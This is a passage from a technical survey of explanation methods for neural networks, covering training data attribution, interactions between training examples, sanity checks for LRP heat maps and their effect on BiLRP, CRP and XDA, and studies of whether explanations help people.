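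Chen and colleagues instead fix every source of randomness, so that the same training weights always produce the same network. This makes exact influences well defined, but they describe only one run, and a network trained with another random seed might depend on different photographs. Which approach is better depends on whether someone wants to explain a network already in use or find out what networks generally learn from a dataset.

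Another problem is outliers that top the list for many unrelated predictions. A list that is nearly the same for a wolf and a whale explains little about either. On AwA2, most of the methods that Yolcu and colleagues tested scored below 0.2 on the identical class test, which means that fewer than one in five of their top images had the predicted class. This doesn't prove that the scores they gave to training images are wrong, because an outlier can influence many predictions.

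GradCos should prevent this, yet it also scored below 0.2. Compressing each gradient to 128 numbers may partly explain the low score, because the cosine similarity of two unrelated 128-dimensional vectors typically differs from zero by about 0.09. Among 30,000 unrelated images, the largest accidental value would probably be above 0.3, enough to hide many real similarities. The benchmark therefore tests particular implementations as well as the formulas behind them.

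### Training examples that act together

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of CIFAR-10 training images whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. They call the images redundant if their joint effect is smaller than that sum, and synergistic if it is larger.

Suppose that the training data may include image A, image B, both or neither. The table shows how much they raise the output in three cases:

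| | Redundant | Synergistic | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average effect of adding A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effect of removing A from the pair | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction coefficient | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A has the same average effect whether the two images are redundant (either is sufficient) or synergistic (both are necessary). Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two cases but don't add up to the effect of the pair. In the redundant case both images score 0, and in the synergistic case each image's score equals the full effect.

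The last row contains Fourier coefficients. If $f(S)$ is the output after training on subset $S$ of $n$ examples, the coefficient for a group $T$ is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

where $|S \cap T|$ is the number of examples from the group that are in the subset. For the redundant pair, this gives (0 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −0.25. Computing every coefficient exactly would require training a network on all $2^n$ subsets. ProxySPEX instead uses the results for a limited number of random subsets, fits a set of small decision trees to predict them, and reads the largest coefficients from the trees.

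For randomly chosen test images, Butler and colleagues found redundancy between very similar training images. They also found synergy between training images of different classes, which may together define a boundary that neither would define alone. Images of a fox and a wolf could interact this way, since a network needs examples of both to learn what separates them.

The method assumes that important large groups contain important smaller ones. The researchers measured this for the words and image patches in a model's input, where it usually held. If it doesn't hold for training images, the decision trees may miss synergistic groups whose members have little effect alone. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single scores. Adding interactions to XDA would also make its maps harder to read, because a pair of training images would need a map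 for each image and another for the test input.

### Results for language models

Non-convexity and approximation errors matter even more for large language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly on most. The paper gives three reasons: approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in the parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

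Differentiating through the whole training run avoids the first two problems. Chen and colleagues did this for a language model with 92 million parameters, and each of their two methods did better than existing alternatives on the objective it was designed for. But that model is tiny by current standards, and the method works only if it can replay the training run.

Kowal and colleagues found effects on "evil" ratings by retraining larger models. These effects are consistent with the negative results, because finding a large group of harmful fine-tuning examples is easier than ranking individual texts from the original training data.

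### Do LRP maps depend on the upper layers?

Researchers began to explore concepts and training data after critics called heat maps unreliable and hard to understand, according to *What is Training Data Attribution?*, part of the documentation for Quanda, the software Yolcu and colleagues used in their benchmark. This criticism is also relevant to BiLRP, CRP and XDA, because they all produce heat maps.

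In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed checking a heat map by replacing the network's weights with random values, from the top layer down, and recomputing the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what those layers learned.

In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf applied this idea to methods with a modified backward pass, including several LRP rules. They found that the maps were largely independent of the later layers for all of these methods except DeepLIFT. They explained that under rules like z-plus, a neuron's shares are never negative and add up to one, so each layer averages the relevance it receives. Repeated averaging makes different starting points look alike.

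Suppose that each layer has two neurons. The left one passes 60% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 40% to the right, and the right one does the reverse. Here is the relevance of the left and right neurons for two opposite starting points:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the left | All relevance starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
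| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two maps are almost identical. The basic rule doesn't have this problem, because its shares can be negative or greater than one. In the earlier example, neuron P passed on shares of 0.75 and 0.25, while neuron Q passed on 2 and −1, so the results differed more than the starting points. However, the basic rule also produces the noise that z-plus suppresses.

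Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticised the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to develop LRP. They made two main points:

- Noise can do well on the test. A map of unrelated pixel values looks very different after randomization, even though it explains nothing.
- Some similarity is to be expected. The lower layers still produce the same activations, and a strongly active channel will probably contribute strongly to the output even if the weights above it are random.

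They also found that explanation methods ranked differently on the randomization test than on tests that change the input and measure the effect on the output. They concluded that the randomization test isn't suitable for ranking these methods.

This is a good reason not to reject a method over one similarity value, but it doesn't refute the argument about repeated averaging. A map may stay similar partly because the lower layers are unchanged and partly because the rule has erased information from the higher layers. The input tests don't separate these causes either, since a map that always highlights the main object could do well if the model's decision usually depends on that object.

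### What this means for BiLRP, CRP and XDA

These three methods depend on differences between the starting points of the backward pass more than an ordinary heat map does. XDA starts from different relevances for each training image, CRP from different channels, and BiLRP from different embedding entries. If the backward pass erases those differences, the methods lose most of what they add to an ordinary heat map.

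For BiLRP, one can work out what would happen. Suppose that every embedding entry produced the same pattern $u$ in the first input and $u'$ in the second, scaled by the entry's activation. The table of feature pairs would then be

$$\sum_m \big(f_m(x)\,u\big) \otimes \big(f_m(x')\,u'\big) = \big(f(x) \cdot f(x')\big)\; u \otimes u'$$

If the maps for different embedding entries all had the same pattern, each pair's score would be the product of two ordinary heat-map values, and the table couldn't show which parts match. BiLRP's success in the digit-matching test shows that this didn't happen in the small network used there. Its gamma rule lies between the basic rule and z-plus, and a high $\gamma$ brings it closer to z-plus, so using one in many layers increases the risk. One can check a particular pair of images by measuring how similar these maps are.

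The choice of propagation rules affects CRP's channel scores less than its heat maps, because a channel's score depends only on the rules used in the layers above it. In a test of these scores, switching off the highest-scoring channels quickly reduced VGG-16's output. The conditional heat maps also depend on the rules used in the layers below. If those layers use z-plus, the maps of two channels active in the same region could look alike even if one responds to colour and the other to shape. Convolutional layers pass relevance only to nearby neurons, so the maps are more likely to be right about the region than about the pattern within it.

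In XDA's wolf example, the averaging rules applied only below VGG-16's fully connected layers. Differences between training images can survive the fully connected layers, and the backward pass hadn't erased all of these differences, since the wolf maps differed at the snout. A ResNet has no fully connected layers below its embedding, so the same combination of rules would begin averaging sooner. A direct test would be to shuffle the starting relevances among the embedding entries and run XDA again. If the new map looked the same, the original map would contain little information about that training image.

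In the tests of heat maps described earlier, Bacha and George masked pixels, and Yolcu and colleagues edited a digit. Both tests measure effects on a network or a score and don't depend on how similar two maps look. Neither included randomised layers, so they don't settle the dispute.

### Do explanations help people?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if people misread it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) asked people to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. Explanations based on typical examples helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed, while LIME's feature scores helped with tabular data. How useful people considered an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them. Similarly, participants in a study by Achtibat and colleagues performed best with CRP but considered it the least clear.

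Example images also did well when people had to judge an image classifier's predictions. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that heat maps were no more effective than the nearest training images. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, heat maps made people working with the classifier less accurate than the classifier alone. The nearest images only had to resemble the test image, so the study shows that similar examples are useful but not that people benefit from accurate influence scores.

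Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023) compared feature scores with examples as explanations in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*. People who saw feature scores relied too much on the model when it was wrong. They made better decisions with examples, apparently because the examples helped them notice when the model was unreliable.

Examples can also mislead. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested heat maps and explanations that match parts of an image to prototypes from the training data. Both kinds made people more likely to trust predictions, including wrong ones. People's judgments of which image parts were similar also differed from the models', and the same problem could affect readers of BiLRP or XDA maps.

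Concept explanations have had some success. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that finds concepts automatically and shows where they appear in an image. In a test of the method, people studied its explanations and then predicted a classifier's decisions for new images. CRAFT improved on earlier methods in two of three scenarios.

Finding an unknown shortcut is harder than predicting a decision. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on known shortcuts, then tested whether feature attribution, concept explanations and rankings of training examples would reveal them to someone who didn't know what to look for. None did so reliably, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to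 a shortcut that the model didn't use. The study didn't include XDA or BiLRP, but their maps would have similar difficulty with blur, because it affects the whole background and has no distinct shape for a heat map to mark.
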